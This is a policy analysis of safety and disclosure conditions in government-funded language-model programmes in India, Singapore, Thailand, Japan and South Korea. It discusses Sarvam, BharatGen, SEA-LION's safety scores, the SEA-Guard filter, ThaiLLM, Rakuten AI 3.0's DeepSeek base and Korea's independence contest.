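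The funded work led to two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which the company presented at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sachdeva reports that Sarvam had subsidised access to about 4,000 chips, and lists both models as open source. Jain and Thakur write that Sarvam trained Sarvam 105B from scratch, and Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, says the same of the company's models in general. So the company could not rely on another developer's safety testing for Sarvam 105B.

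The company did publish a model card for Sarvam 105B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sachdeva cites it and reports high scores for general knowledge (90.6 on a test called MMLU), mathematics (98.6 on Math500) and coding, but no safety score. An overview of industrial policy might omit a safety score even if the card contains one. More importantly, the card does not prove that IndiaAI required one as a condition of funding. Developers who release open weights commonly publish model cards, and IndiaAI's published terms do not list them as a requirement.

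The April 2025 award was for a model with 120 billion parameters, but Sarvam delivered one with 105 billion. Jain and Thakur give both figures, in two versions of the same table. IndiaAI may have agreed to a change, or the size may never have been binding, and outsiders cannot tell which. The agreement could also have included a safety test, or dropped one, without outsiders knowing.

In November 2026 Sarvam's conduct became a public issue because of the nationality of the models it offered, not their safety. The company had launched a service called Token Factory, which runs Chinese and Indian models on chips in India for paying customers. Critics asked whether a company that had received state support for an Indian model should make money from Chinese ones (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said the government had found no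 misuse of its assistance (webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026). According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government reasoned that it had paid to develop indigenous models and that the commercial services were a separate matter. Sarvam said it ran the platform on chips bought with private money.

By that reasoning, a funding condition applies only to the funded model. Even a strict testing clause in Sarvam's award would not cover the Chinese models it offers to Indian customers, although some of those customers may well trust the models more because Sarvam hosts them. The episode is also a rare case of MeitY publicly checking a grantee, though the reports describe only a check on where the money and chips had gone.

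### BharatGen and the releases of November 2026

BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, has the largest known award. It gets 9.9 billion rupees, according to a press release in The Tribune, *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission*. That is about ten times the subsidy reported for Sarvam. BharatGen plans to build models with up to a trillion parameters. So far it has released a small text model called Param-1, a larger one called Param2 that handles 22 Indian languages, and several models for speech and documents. It is also adapting its models to specific fields, including traditional medicine.

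The government has more influence over BharatGen than over a start-up, because a public university leads the work and the state pays for much of it. In *Launch of BharatGen*, the government's science department (DST) promised that the project would publish "detailed technical recipes" so that others could build on its models. That promise covers how to make a model but not how it might fail. The gap matters because BharatGen's first fields include health and farming, where a wrong dose or pesticide can do harm even if the user means none, and few of the usual safety tests exist in the smaller Indian languages.

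IndiaAI itself has released some of the models it funds. On 4 November 2026 it released two sets, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). One was Soket's EKA-1, an open model for mathematics, programming and carrying out tasks with software tools. Soket's chief executive said the company had tailored it to banking, financial services and cybersecurity. The other was Zenteiq's Dhīr, which comes in versions of 2 and 5 billion parameters and can run on a phone without an internet connection. Zenteiq intends it for defence, government, schools and industry.

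A cautious funder would want to test both models before release. EKA-1 is open to everyone, and skill in defending computer networks often helps with attacking them. Nobody can monitor Dhīr's answers on a phone that is offline, or be sure of replacing a faulty copy. IANS reports what officials and the two companies said about autonomy, languages and efficiency, but mentions no safety test. *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), an IANS report carried in Prokerala, mentions none either. It covers a language model and a speech model that MeitY launched on 26 November. Their developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, was one of the first four winners, and is probably Gan AI under a new name, since Gan AI was the winner chosen for text-to-speech. Chariot trained its models from scratch and reported gains of 5 to 8 per cent on Indian languages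 with the same amount of computing.

News reports of a launch are weak evidence about safety testing, since a company may test thoroughly without telling a journalist. But they do show what the ministry chooses to advertise, and that IndiaAI has a say when a model is released. The government has a second opportunity to ask for testing when models are listed on AIKosh, its platform for sharing datasets and models, where it expects the funded models to appear. AIKosh hosted 279 models in February 2026 and already has facilities for testing and benchmarking. IndiaAI could ask for a model card and test results before listing a model there, which would reach even developers who spent their grants long ago.

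### Safety tools as separate projects

The IndiaAI Mission spends money on safety through a part of the programme called "Safe and Trusted AI". MeitY announced its first eight projects on 30 January 2025, in the same press release as the call for models. It also announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute and reported that IndiaAI had launched a second round for tools in areas such as watermarking, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

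Several of the eight projects would be useful to the model developers. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is working with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre on gaps in the tests used for language models. IIIT Delhi and the same centre are developing a three-step process for certifying fairness, which begins with an assessment of the risk of bias and ends with a test. Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit that lets citizens help audit algorithms, and IIT Jodhpur is looking for ways to remove chosen material from an open model without damaging its other abilities.

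In its press release, MeitY did not connect these projects with the models it was about to fund, and no published term for the model developers mentions the projects' tools. The tools did not yet exist in January 2025, so MeitY could hardly have required developers to use them then. It could have reserved the right to require them later, and it had another chance to act at the next selections, in September 2025 and after.

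The fullest description of what IndiaAI wants from a safety tool is in IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*. Applicants must cover at least two of four areas:

- how a model copes with unfamiliar data, mixed languages and attempts to manipulate it
- how the surrounding system copes with heavy traffic, weak connections and failures
- how often the model produces harmful output, and whether it works worse for smaller language communities
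- whether outsiders can extract private data or copy the model

A tool that did all this well would be close to what a funder needs to check a national language model, including its handling of the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians type. But a tool needs to cover only two areas, so a team could build one that covers traffic surges and data leaks but not harmful output.

IndiaAI also judges these applicants on whether they have partners and a "clear and pragmatic Adoption Strategy", so toolmakers have to find their own users. If IndiaAI planned to make its model developers use the tools, the call would presumably mention it, because guaranteed users would attract applicants. This is the best published evidence that use is voluntary, though it is indirect.

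IndiaAI pays a team at most 10 million rupees for one year, about a thousandth of BharatGen's award. The team cannot spend the money on computers, and IndiaAI gives it no computing time, although it subsidises computing for hundreds of other projects. Running thousands of test questions through a model with 105 billion parameters takes expensive chips, so a university team may have to test its tool on much smaller models than those the state funds.

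The published conditions for the toolmakers are more detailed than those for the model developers. Toolmakers must report progress at least every six months, submit audited accounts every year, return unspent money and get permission before they work with a foreign partner. These terms cover grants of 10 million rupees, but IndiaAI has published nothing comparable for model developers' awards worth hundreds of times as much. The terms also give government bodies a free licence to use the finished tool for non-commercial purposes. IndiaAI could therefore run the tool on each funded model before releasing the next block of computing time.

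## What do Southeast Asian governments require of the models they fund?

Singapore and Thailand fund language models, and neither country's programme documents list a safety test that a model must pass before release. Singapore has made a general promise that its models will meet safety principles, and the team behind SEA-LION now publishes safety scores in seven languages. But the team has released recent versions with a warning that it did not train them for safety and that users should do so themselves. Thai officials describe their model, ThaiLLM, mostly in terms of national independence, cost and knowledge of Thai.

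| Country | Who pays | Model | Base | Safety terms in programme documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | National Research Foundation | SEA-LION | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) in the newest version | A general promise to meet "AI ethics and safety principles", with no named test |
| Singapore | National Research Foundation | MERaLiON | IMDA's programme page names none | The same promise |
| Thailand | Digital Economy and Society Development Fund | ThaiLLM | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | None in the official descriptions |

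### A programme that builds its own models

Singapore launched its S$70 million National Multimodal LLM Programme in December 2023. The National Research Foundation (NRF), a government body, funds it, according to A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023). IMDA runs the programme with the two developers, AI Singapore, which builds SEA-LION, and A*STAR, which builds speech models. The announcement already named both developers, whereas Japan and India chose theirs from applicants.

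NRF launched AI Singapore as the national AI research programme in 2017, and IMDA is one of the agencies that steer it. The same few public bodies therefore fund SEA-LION, supervise the work and write the code.

A condition on the grantee then becomes an internal rule of the programme, such as AI Singapore holding back a model until someone has red-teamed it. Such a rule could be stricter than anything in a Japanese or Indian award. A ministry that invites applications has to publish at least some of its terms so that applicants can read them, but Singapore has no such reason to publish its internal rules. NRF may also have a grant agreement with AI Singapore that contains safety duties.

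The programme was originally planned to last two years and produce a SEA-LION model of 30 to 50 billion parameters. It has far exceeded both figures. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's September technical report, describes a model with 120 billion parameters and credits NRF's funding initiative for national language models.

### Five families of foreign weights

The first SEA-LION models had 3 and 7 billion parameters and covered 11 languages, according to *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities* (Thian and Hirdaramani, December 2023). AI Singapore trained these small models from scratch, and has since built on weights from five outside developers.

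| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 4 | Gemma (Google), Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL (Alibaba), Apertus (Swiss public institutions) |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 E2B (Google) |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) |

AI Singapore now changes the base model it builds on every few months. It released a version built on Qwen3 in November 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Alibaba Cloud supports launch of new AISG language model for Southeast Asia* (2025). *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) followed in February. Version 4.5 came out on 20 May 2026, according to Montalan (2026), a member of the team, and the Nvidia version came out in September.

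Safeguards differ between base models, so a safety test of one SEA-LION version reveals little about the next. A funder who wanted assurance would have to ask for a test at every release. That would slow the work down, because a thorough red-teaming exercise could easily take longer than adapting the model. AI Singapore completed continued pretraining of the larger Nvidia model on 32 chips in under eight days, and the remaining training took another day.

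*SEA-LION*, the paper on version 3, documents a loss in following instructions, similar to the kind of loss the GPT-OSS Swallow team found. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, English and code. Meta's model had scored 77.0 on an English test of this skill, and the paper's figures imply that the score fell to about 59 afterwards.

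The team then repaired the damage. It fine-tuned the model on about 17 million examples and merged it with Meta's original and other Llama models, combining their parameters into one set. The finished model scored 80.4, better than the original. Refusals of dangerous requests could fade in the same way. It is unclear whether the repairs would restore them, because the paper's main results track language skills, conversation and reasoning through each stage but don't measure refusals. One training stage is called "alignment", a word that often refers to safety, but the team used it to make the model more helpful and teach it which of two answers people prefer.

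### What the programme promises

At the launch, A*STAR and its partners said that guardrails were needed "to ensure that our model fulfils AI ethics and safety principles". IMDA was to bring together people working on data, governance, testing and benchmarks, alongside research into AI safety and alignment. This commitment is clearer than anything in GENIAC's scoring tables, but it leaves out which principles apply, who checks the model against them and what happens if it falls short. The announcement also mentions AI Verify, IMDA's project for AI testing tools, but as a help to companies in general, not as a requirement for SEA-LION.

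In February 2026 a member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked whether the programme had met its objectives and what indicators the government used to judge it. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that scientists and engineers had learned to build and adapt models, that the central bank and Indonesia's GoTo Group had used them, and that the teams were working with Google and Microsoft. It gave no numerical indicators and did not mention safety, although a "trusted environment" for AI had been one of the programme's three goals. The reply is only two paragraphs long, so the ministry may track more than it mentioned. But the question gave it a clear opportunity to describe any safety checks, and it would have had good reason to do so if it had them.

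### Who has to make SEA-LION safe?

IMDA calls the SEA-LION models safety-tuned, but AI Singapore warns in the model card for version 4.5, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, "The model has not been aligned for safety." AI Singapore also discloses in the card that nobody tested how well the model resists adversarial prompts.

IMDA last updated its page in January 2026, before version 4.5 came out, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the card for an earlier model, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, carries the same notice. IMDA may have meant another version. Still, a charity or government office that read only IMDA's page would be misled about at least these two models.

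The notice describes only what AI Singapore did, and a model without added safety training can still have some safeguards. AI Singapore built version 4.5 from Alibaba's finished assistant, Qwen3.6, and trained it to imitate a larger Qwen model. It probably still refuses some of what Alibaba taught it to refuse, but users would have to find out how much and in which languages.

The card documents the model quite well. It names the base model, the larger model used as a teacher, the training data, the funder and the tests of language ability. AI Singapore also promises to leave each card unchanged as a record of the released model. It publishes technical reports less regularly. When *OpenSeal*, a paper on a competing Southeast Asian model, appeared in February 2026, AI Singapore had published no report on version 4, so users had to rely on the cards. The programme's published terms require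 neither cards nor technical reports.

AI Singapore expects "developers and users" to do their own safety fine-tuning, and disclaims liability. There is a reasonable case for this, since a bank and a school need different safeguards and each knows its own users better than AI Singapore does. A clear warning is also more useful to them than a vague assurance. Someone who wants to misuse a model could download Qwen from Alibaba instead. Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is not meant to compete with the world's most capable models.

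But many of the intended users are poorly equipped to do this work. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* lists the women's rights group AWARE and UN Women among the model's adopters. UN Women plans to use SEA-LION in a service that lets workers in Thailand file complaints in their own language. AI Singapore also held a developer challenge with 235 teams. One winner gives people guidance on using medical devices, and another runs an AI server for remote schools without internet access. The teams had about two months, and it seems unlikely that many of them could train a model in that time to handle a suicidal teenager or a question about insulin. If a dozen groups each tried, they would duplicate work that AI Singapore could do once.

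The argument that Qwen is available anyway also fails for the languages in which SEA-LION adds the most. On AI Singapore's general index of ability, the adaptation raised the larger Nvidia model's score from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil and from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese. Someone who wanted to write fraudulent messages in Tamil would get far more help from the state-funded adaptation than from the original model.

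### The safety scores of September 2026

AI Singapore began reporting safety separately with version 4.8 of its models. It tests them with SEA-HELM, its own set of benchmarks for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-HELM now includes SEA-SafeguardBench, in which a model has to tell acceptable prompts and responses from harmful or culturally inappropriate ones. The team ran every test eight times, averaged the results, and adjusted the scores for guessing, so zero means that a model did no better than chance.

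| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (base) | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Super (base) | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

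The Indonesian result is worrying. Indonesian has by far the most speakers of the seven languages, and the adapted models got worse at recognising harmful material in it, with safety scores falling by 8.3 and 5.9 points at the two model sizes. Their general score in Indonesian rose slightly over the same training, so a funder who looked only at the general index would have seen an improvement.

The smaller model also lost almost 11 points in Thai. This may be partly because AI Singapore finished it by merging it with another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which scores only 14.1 on the Thai safety task. Small differences in the table, such as the larger model's in Vietnamese, probably mean nothing.

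Tamil's score, by contrast, rose from zero to 65.6 in the larger model, the highest in the table. Nvidia's original model could barely process Tamil, so it could not recognise threats written in it. Adaptation can therefore improve safety as well as damage it, and only a test in each language will show which has happened. *SEA-LION-v4.8* lists uneven safety results as a limitation. It gives no scores for Khmer or Lao, although the training data included both.

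These scores also don't fully measure safe behaviour, because a model may correctly label a request as harmful and still answer it. Testing for this requires red-teaming, which IMDA has organised separately in a public challenge. AI Singapore released the models with these scores, including the zeros, so any pass mark the programme has was low enough to allow the release of a model that does no better than chance in Burmese and Tamil.

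### A separate filter

AI Singapore has put more of its safety work into a separate product. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of filters that AI Singapore developed with Google and the Thai institute VISTEC. An operator can use a filter to block harmful prompts before they reach a language model, harmful answers before they reach the user, or both.

The team wanted the filter to catch what English-language filters miss, such as a prompt that assumes every Indonesian is Muslim. Few such examples existed, so the team had language models write them, across 53 subjects such as food, festivals and politics. Another model then judged each example ten times, and the spread of its verdicts determined whether the example counted as safe, sensitive or harmful. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers each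 checked 100 examples and found that about 8 per cent were both poorly written and poorly labelled, most of them in Burmese.

The largest filter scored 79.5 out of 100 at spotting harmful prompts and 75.2 at spotting harmful responses, while Google's ShieldGemma scored 75.1 on prompts but only 55.2 on responses. This is an advance for the region, and public money helped pay for the SEA-LION models behind it. The team built the middle-sized filter on Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL, one of the models that carry the notice about safety. The notice doesn't rule out this use, because a filter only has to classify text and never has to refuse anything.

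The programme's published terms don't require anyone who runs SEA-LION to install SEA-Guard. A careful company might well install it, but someone who downloads the weights to misuse them would leave it out, so a filter can't replace safety training in a model with open weights.

### MERaLiON

The programme's other model, MERaLiON, raises different risks. A*STAR launched it in December 2024. It is built to understand speech in the region's languages, including Singlish and sentences that mix languages, and can also infer a speaker's emotions, gender and intentions. IMDA supports a consortium that is exploring uses for the model, including customer support, detecting health and emotional problems, and "agentic decision-making". The consortium's members include DBS Bank, Grab and a health ministry office.

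A model that misjudges a caller's emotional state could do harm without producing dangerous text, so a test like SEA-SafeguardBench would miss the error. A suitable test would compare error rates across accents, ages and languages. IMDA describes SEA-LION as safe but does not say the same of MERaLiON, and its programme page mentions no test of this kind.

### Thailand

Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Development Fund gave ThaiLLM 80 million baht in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Phuket News' *New B80m project to build AI infrastructure* (2026). The Big Data Institute, a government agency, leads the work with two ministries, the state laboratory NECTEC, universities and companies. The state also supplied computing time on LANTA, the national supercomputer. Thailand could therefore have attached a safety condition to the grant or to the computing time.

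The project has produced models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. NSTDA, the public research agency that runs LANTA, calls ThaiLLM "home-grown". Thai institutions collected the data and trained the models, but they started from Alibaba's weights. The smaller model derives from Qwen3-8B-Base, according to the hosting service's page for *ThaiLLM-8B* (2025), and the larger one from Qwen3-30B-A3B, according to *ThaiLLM-30B-NVFP4*, AGIcafet's model card for a compressed copy.

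The published ThaiLLM models are meant for other developers to build on. They continue text but have not been fine-tuned to act as assistants, and the smaller one started from a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had not fine-tuned either. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, so the smaller model probably inherited few safeguards and has few to lose. That leaves nearly all of the safety work to whoever turns it into a product.

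The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* lists the four organisations that did this for the launch: NECTEC, the AI association AIEAT, and the technology companies SCB 10X and KBTG. SCB 10X's contribution uses Typhoon-S, which has no separate safety requirement. A testing clause in the fund's grant would not automatically bind these companies. The project could have required them to test through the licence, but it chose Apache 2.0, which requires no tests and lets people use and alter the models almost without restriction.

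Officials describe this division of labour as deliberate. Tiranee Achalakul, who heads the Big Data Institute, told GovInsider (*Thai government to launch local-language LLM this September*, 2025) that a government agency's job is to provide basic infrastructure on which others can build. That would be a fair description if ThaiLLM were only a download, but the state is also running it as a service for people who may never have heard of fine-tuning. The government offers the model to the public on a free website and plans to hand out five million one-year subscriptions to AI services, including ThaiLLM. It intends to use data from this rollout to improve the model.

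By May 2026, nearly 8,000 developers were testing or using the platform, and applications included a tourism bot and a medical chatbot that gives preliminary health advice. A funder would most want to see test results in Thai for products like the medical chatbot.

In July 2026 an outside group, AGIcafet, released a version of the larger model compressed from 61 to 18 gigabytes, which can run on a desktop machine. The group checked carefully whether compression had changed the model. Scores on Thai barely changed, but the group warned that the compressed model may paraphrase a legal text when asked to quote it. The group's published tests cover knowledge, reasoning and language, but not harmful output. If the Big Data Institute had run a safety test before the first release, groups like this would at least have had a baseline for comparison.

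Neither NSTDA nor the Government Public Relations Department's *MDES Accelerates ThaiLLM Development to Power Homegrown AI and Boost Digital GDP* mentions a duty to test ThaiLLM, document its risks or red-team it. Their discussion of security is about keeping sensitive data inside Thailand. The fund's agreement with the project could still require testing, risk documentation or red-teaming.

### Across the border

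Singapore's choices also affect Indonesia. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes how Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model, builds on SEA-LION. SEA-LION version 3 builds partly on Google's Gemma 2. An Indonesian user may thus depend on safety work by three developers in three countries, and the documented public funding for those models comes from Singapore. The potential audience includes the 38 million monthly users of the payment app GoPay who, according to Google DeepMind, have access to Dira, an AI assistant from GoTo. If NRF or IMDA required a test in Indonesian, it would protect people outside Singapore who have no influence over the programme.

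A general law can bind a developer whatever its grant agreement contains. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, sorts AI systems by risk and requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they are used. This requirement would apply to a state-funded model if a company built it into a high-risk system, but publishing the model's weights alone might not trigger it.

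## Must a funded developer say which foreign model it built on?

The published terms of Japan's GENIAC programme do not require developers to tell the public which model they built on. Rakuten, the online shopping and telecoms group, used GENIAC money to build what it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and released it without naming a base model. Users soon found signs in its files that it was built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. South Korea is far stricter about origin, and in January 2026 it dropped a leading team from its national contest for using a component with Alibaba's weights. But a developer can still satisfy the Korean rule with a model that readily gives dangerous answers.

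### Why a safety reviewer needs the name

A reviewer who knows the base model can start with what others have already learned about it. Suppose researchers have published a prompt that reliably makes the base model give instructions for building a weapon. The reviewer can try that prompt on the derivative model in minutes, but might never think to do so without knowing which base model the developer used.

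The foreign model's name is still useful after release. If the original developer fixes a fault, the fix does not reach derivative models, because each has its own copy of the parameters. The grantee has to repeat its training on the corrected base or repair its own model, and companies that run the derivative need to know which base it uses so they can tell that a warning about the fault concerns them.

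The exact version matters too, since developers change both safety training and licences from one release to the next. Some licences contain safety rules. DeepSeek's model licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its use restrictions as an enforceable term. These include a ban on military use. If a grantee leaves out the licence text, its users may never learn about the restrictions.

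In October 2025, two Rakuten managers told a communications ministry panel on AI security that the company shared other developers' concern about hidden risks from base models (Saito and Hirate, 2025, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*). They hoped the ministry's planned security guidelines would help developers reduce the risks of relying on open-source models. Rakuten's GENIAC project was then about two months old.

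### Rakuten AI 3.0

NEDO selected Rakuten for GENIAC's third round in July 2025. Rakuten (2025) planned to start work in August on an open-weight model that would use new techniques to enlarge its memory and draw on more information when it answered. The company did not mention a base model.

Rakuten unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0 on 18 December. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, with about 700 billion parameters in total but only about 40 billion active for each token. Rakuten's announcement (2025) described it as the product of "leveraging the best models from the open source community" and of the company's own Japanese and English data. METI's director of AI industry strategy, Watanabe Takuya, welcomed the "successful development" of such models. A specialist could already have guessed the model's origin, because the announcement included design details that match DeepSeek V3, such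 as the use of eight specialised experts and one shared expert for each token.

Rakuten released the weights on 17 March 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its announcement this time credited "the best from the open source community", without the word "models" (Rakuten, 2026). The company reported tests of Japanese culture and history, advanced reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but no safety test. Neither announcement mentions the memory techniques promised in July.

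Users then opened the configuration file, which tells software how to load the model, and found the label "deepseek_v3". Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the model's size and context length (how much text it can handle at once) also matched DeepSeek V3. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that both models have 61 layers of the same width. The article is openly hostile to Rakuten and calls the model a rebranded DeepSeek V3.

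The label alone doesn't prove that, because a configuration file describes a model's architecture, and a company could copy the architecture and train new parameters from scratch. The label doesn't identify a particular release either. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 carries the same one, as shown on the page for *Update LICENSE*, town24's proposed edit to R1's licence.

The other evidence is stronger. Rakuten acknowledged using open-source models, and it announced a finished model less than five months after starting the project, very little time to train 671 billion parameters from scratch. According to King of Computer Media, Rakuten also added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after users complained. Rakuten very probably started from DeepSeek's weights, though it's unclear which release it used. Anyone can download both models' weights, and comparing them directly would come close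 to settling the matter.

Calling the model "rebranded" is probably unfair, since Rakuten reports extensive further training on its own data. The model scored 8.88 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation test, against 8.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the comparison table in the December announcement leaves out DeepSeek, the base model, so readers can't tell how much of the score came from Rakuten's work. That matters for a subsidised project. Comparing Rakuten's model with DeepSeek on a safety test would show whether the further training had strengthened or weakened the base model's safeguards.

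### The licence and the response

King of Computer Media reports that Rakuten first removed the text of DeepSeek's MIT licence and put the model under Apache 2.0. The MIT licence allows almost any use, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with the software. On this account, Rakuten broke that condition and then at least partly corrected the mistake.

Rakuten's licence obligations depend on which DeepSeek release it started from. According to a post in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, DeepSeek first released V3 with the code under the MIT licence but the weights under its own licence. R1 came entirely under MIT. If Rakuten started from the original V3 weights, it also had to pass on DeepSeek's restrictions on use, which Apache 2.0 does not contain, and a copyright notice would not be enough. If it started from R1 or from a later V3 release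 under MIT, the notice may have solved most of the problem. Rakuten could settle which terms applied by naming the release.

According to King of Computer Media, Rakuten had made no public statement about the complaints by 20 March, three days after the release. The silence is harder to explain because the company had openly credited the French model Mistral-7B as the base of its first language model. The model card for version 3.0, by Rakuten (2026), still named no base in July. In the card, Rakuten gives the model's size, languages and licence, warns in one paragraph that it may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs", and tells users to add their own safeguards. The card recorded only 81 downloads in the previous month, so few outsiders were probably relying on the model, but Rakuten had been offering it to its own services since December.

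The criticism in Japan was mainly about honesty. Isono and Kumagai (2026), in *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, a brief from a government-affiliated research institute, cite press reports that the model may have had a Chinese base. They argue that careless use of the phrase "domestic AI" damaged trust in the whole industry. They would rather have checks on a model's inputs and outputs, and audits after deployment, than ban Chinese models or force developers to reveal a model's inner details. Such checks would catch many faults whatever the base was, but they would work better if the auditor knew the base. A developer can name it without revealing how it did its own training.

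In May, Rakuten's chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, told a government panel that Japan would fall behind if it tried to make everything at home. He said the state should keep supporting domestic AI built on global open-source models, provided there was no problem with economic security or cybersecurity. His paper does not mention DeepSeek or propose that grantees disclose their base models, although officials could hardly apply his condition without knowing which models grantees had used.

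### Rakuten's own safety checks

Rakuten's model card is thin, but the company has described its safety work elsewhere. In its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it said it classifies AI risks by Japanese and international standards. Saito and Hirate told the ministry panel that a new AI service at Rakuten goes through an internal review, a security scan, and an audit with red-teaming before release, and that the company monitors it afterwards. They also said that filters block private data, attempts to manipulate the model, and violent or hateful content.

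Rakuten can also hold back a product until it meets a numerical standard. When the company built a customer service assistant for its mobile phone business, just under 70 per cent of the assistant's answers were correct at first. Rakuten set a threshold of 85 per cent and reached it before the full launch in December 2024. This threshold was for accuracy, but a company could set one for harmful answers in the same way.

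These procedures protect people who use Rakuten's services, but someone who downloads the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 gets neither the filters nor the monitoring. Rakuten may well have red-teamed the model before releasing it, but it has published no results. The managers' summary of their 30-point review covers whether a project uses generative AI or an older kind, and the privacy and copyright of training data. It doesn't include the origin of the base model.

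### What the funder could have asked

A funded developer that builds on another developer's model and drops that model's licence could well breach the compulsory item on intellectual property in GENIAC's scoring table. To check, NEDO would need to know the base model and its licence.

NEDO may have known the base model from Rakuten's confidential proposal. If Rakuten cleared its December announcement with the agency, as the 2025 terms required, NEDO could also have asked which open-source models the company meant and had the answer included in the announcement. Telling NEDO privately would be enough for a government reviewer, but it would not help a hospital or start-up that downloads the model and later reads about a flaw in DeepSeek.

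The controversy came too late to affect the terms of the next round, which closed to applicants two days after Rakuten's release. NEDO could still have asked the winners to name their base models in the project summaries. Five of the 16 did not name theirs.

After the release, the May 2026 call for robot models added a term that lets officials direct a recipient's choice of base model. The timing suggests a connection with Rakuten, but the briefing slides give no reason for the term. Officials could use it to exclude Chinese models, unsafe models, or both.

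A simple disclosure rule would be easy to follow, since any developer that adapts a model knows which one it downloaded. But disclosure can hurt the company. Some Japanese users objected to any public money going into a model with a Chinese base, and a grantee that expects this reaction has a reason to be vague. An outright ban on Chinese bases would give it a stronger reason. METI could weaken the incentive by stating publicly that grantees may use foreign weights, as long as they name them and test the result.

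### South Korea's contest

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build "independent" foundation models with state support, including computing time, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. To stay in the programme, a team's model had to be its own work. The ministry accepted that developers learn from open-source designs, but in its first review it required a team that used one to at least reset the weights and do the training itself.

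A team could therefore use DeepSeek's architecture and still qualify, as long as it started from random parameters. Rakuten AI 3.0 would almost certainly fail this test, as would Sarvam-M, which was reportedly built on a Mistral model.

The rule gave rivals and outside engineers a reason to inspect the models, and disputes broke out around the New Year. The head of Sionic AI, a start-up outside the contest, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, citing a close match between certain small sets of parameters. Upstage presented its training records in public, and other engineers pointed out that these parameters are often similar in models with no common origin. The head of Sionic AI then apologised. The training records were better evidence in this case than a similarity score because they showed the model developing from random initial parameters.

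The complaint against Naver Cloud proved correct. Its model processed images with an encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use) whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver admitted this but said that the encoder was a standard component, chosen for practical reasons, and that it had developed the core of the model itself.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January 2026.

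| Team | Main dispute over origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | None prominent | Continued |
| SK Telecom | Resemblance to DeepSeek's architecture and code | Continued |
| Upstage | Alleged reuse of Zhipu's weights, later withdrawn | Continued |
| Naver Cloud | Image encoder with Alibaba's weights | Dropped for failing the independence rule |
| NC AI | None prominent | Dropped for its lower overall score |

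Naver Cloud scored high enough overall to continue, but the ministry dropped it under the independence rule. The ministry had expected to drop only one team. It then reopened the contest for a replacement and chose Motif Technologies in February.

### Proof of origin and proof of safety

Safety seems to have played a small part in the Korean scores. The ministry gave 40 of 100 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' judgement. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, ran benchmarks worth 10 of the 40 benchmark points, and safety appears to have been one of several subjects they covered. If so, a team could offset a poor safety result with better mathematics, though it could not do the same for a borrowed encoder.

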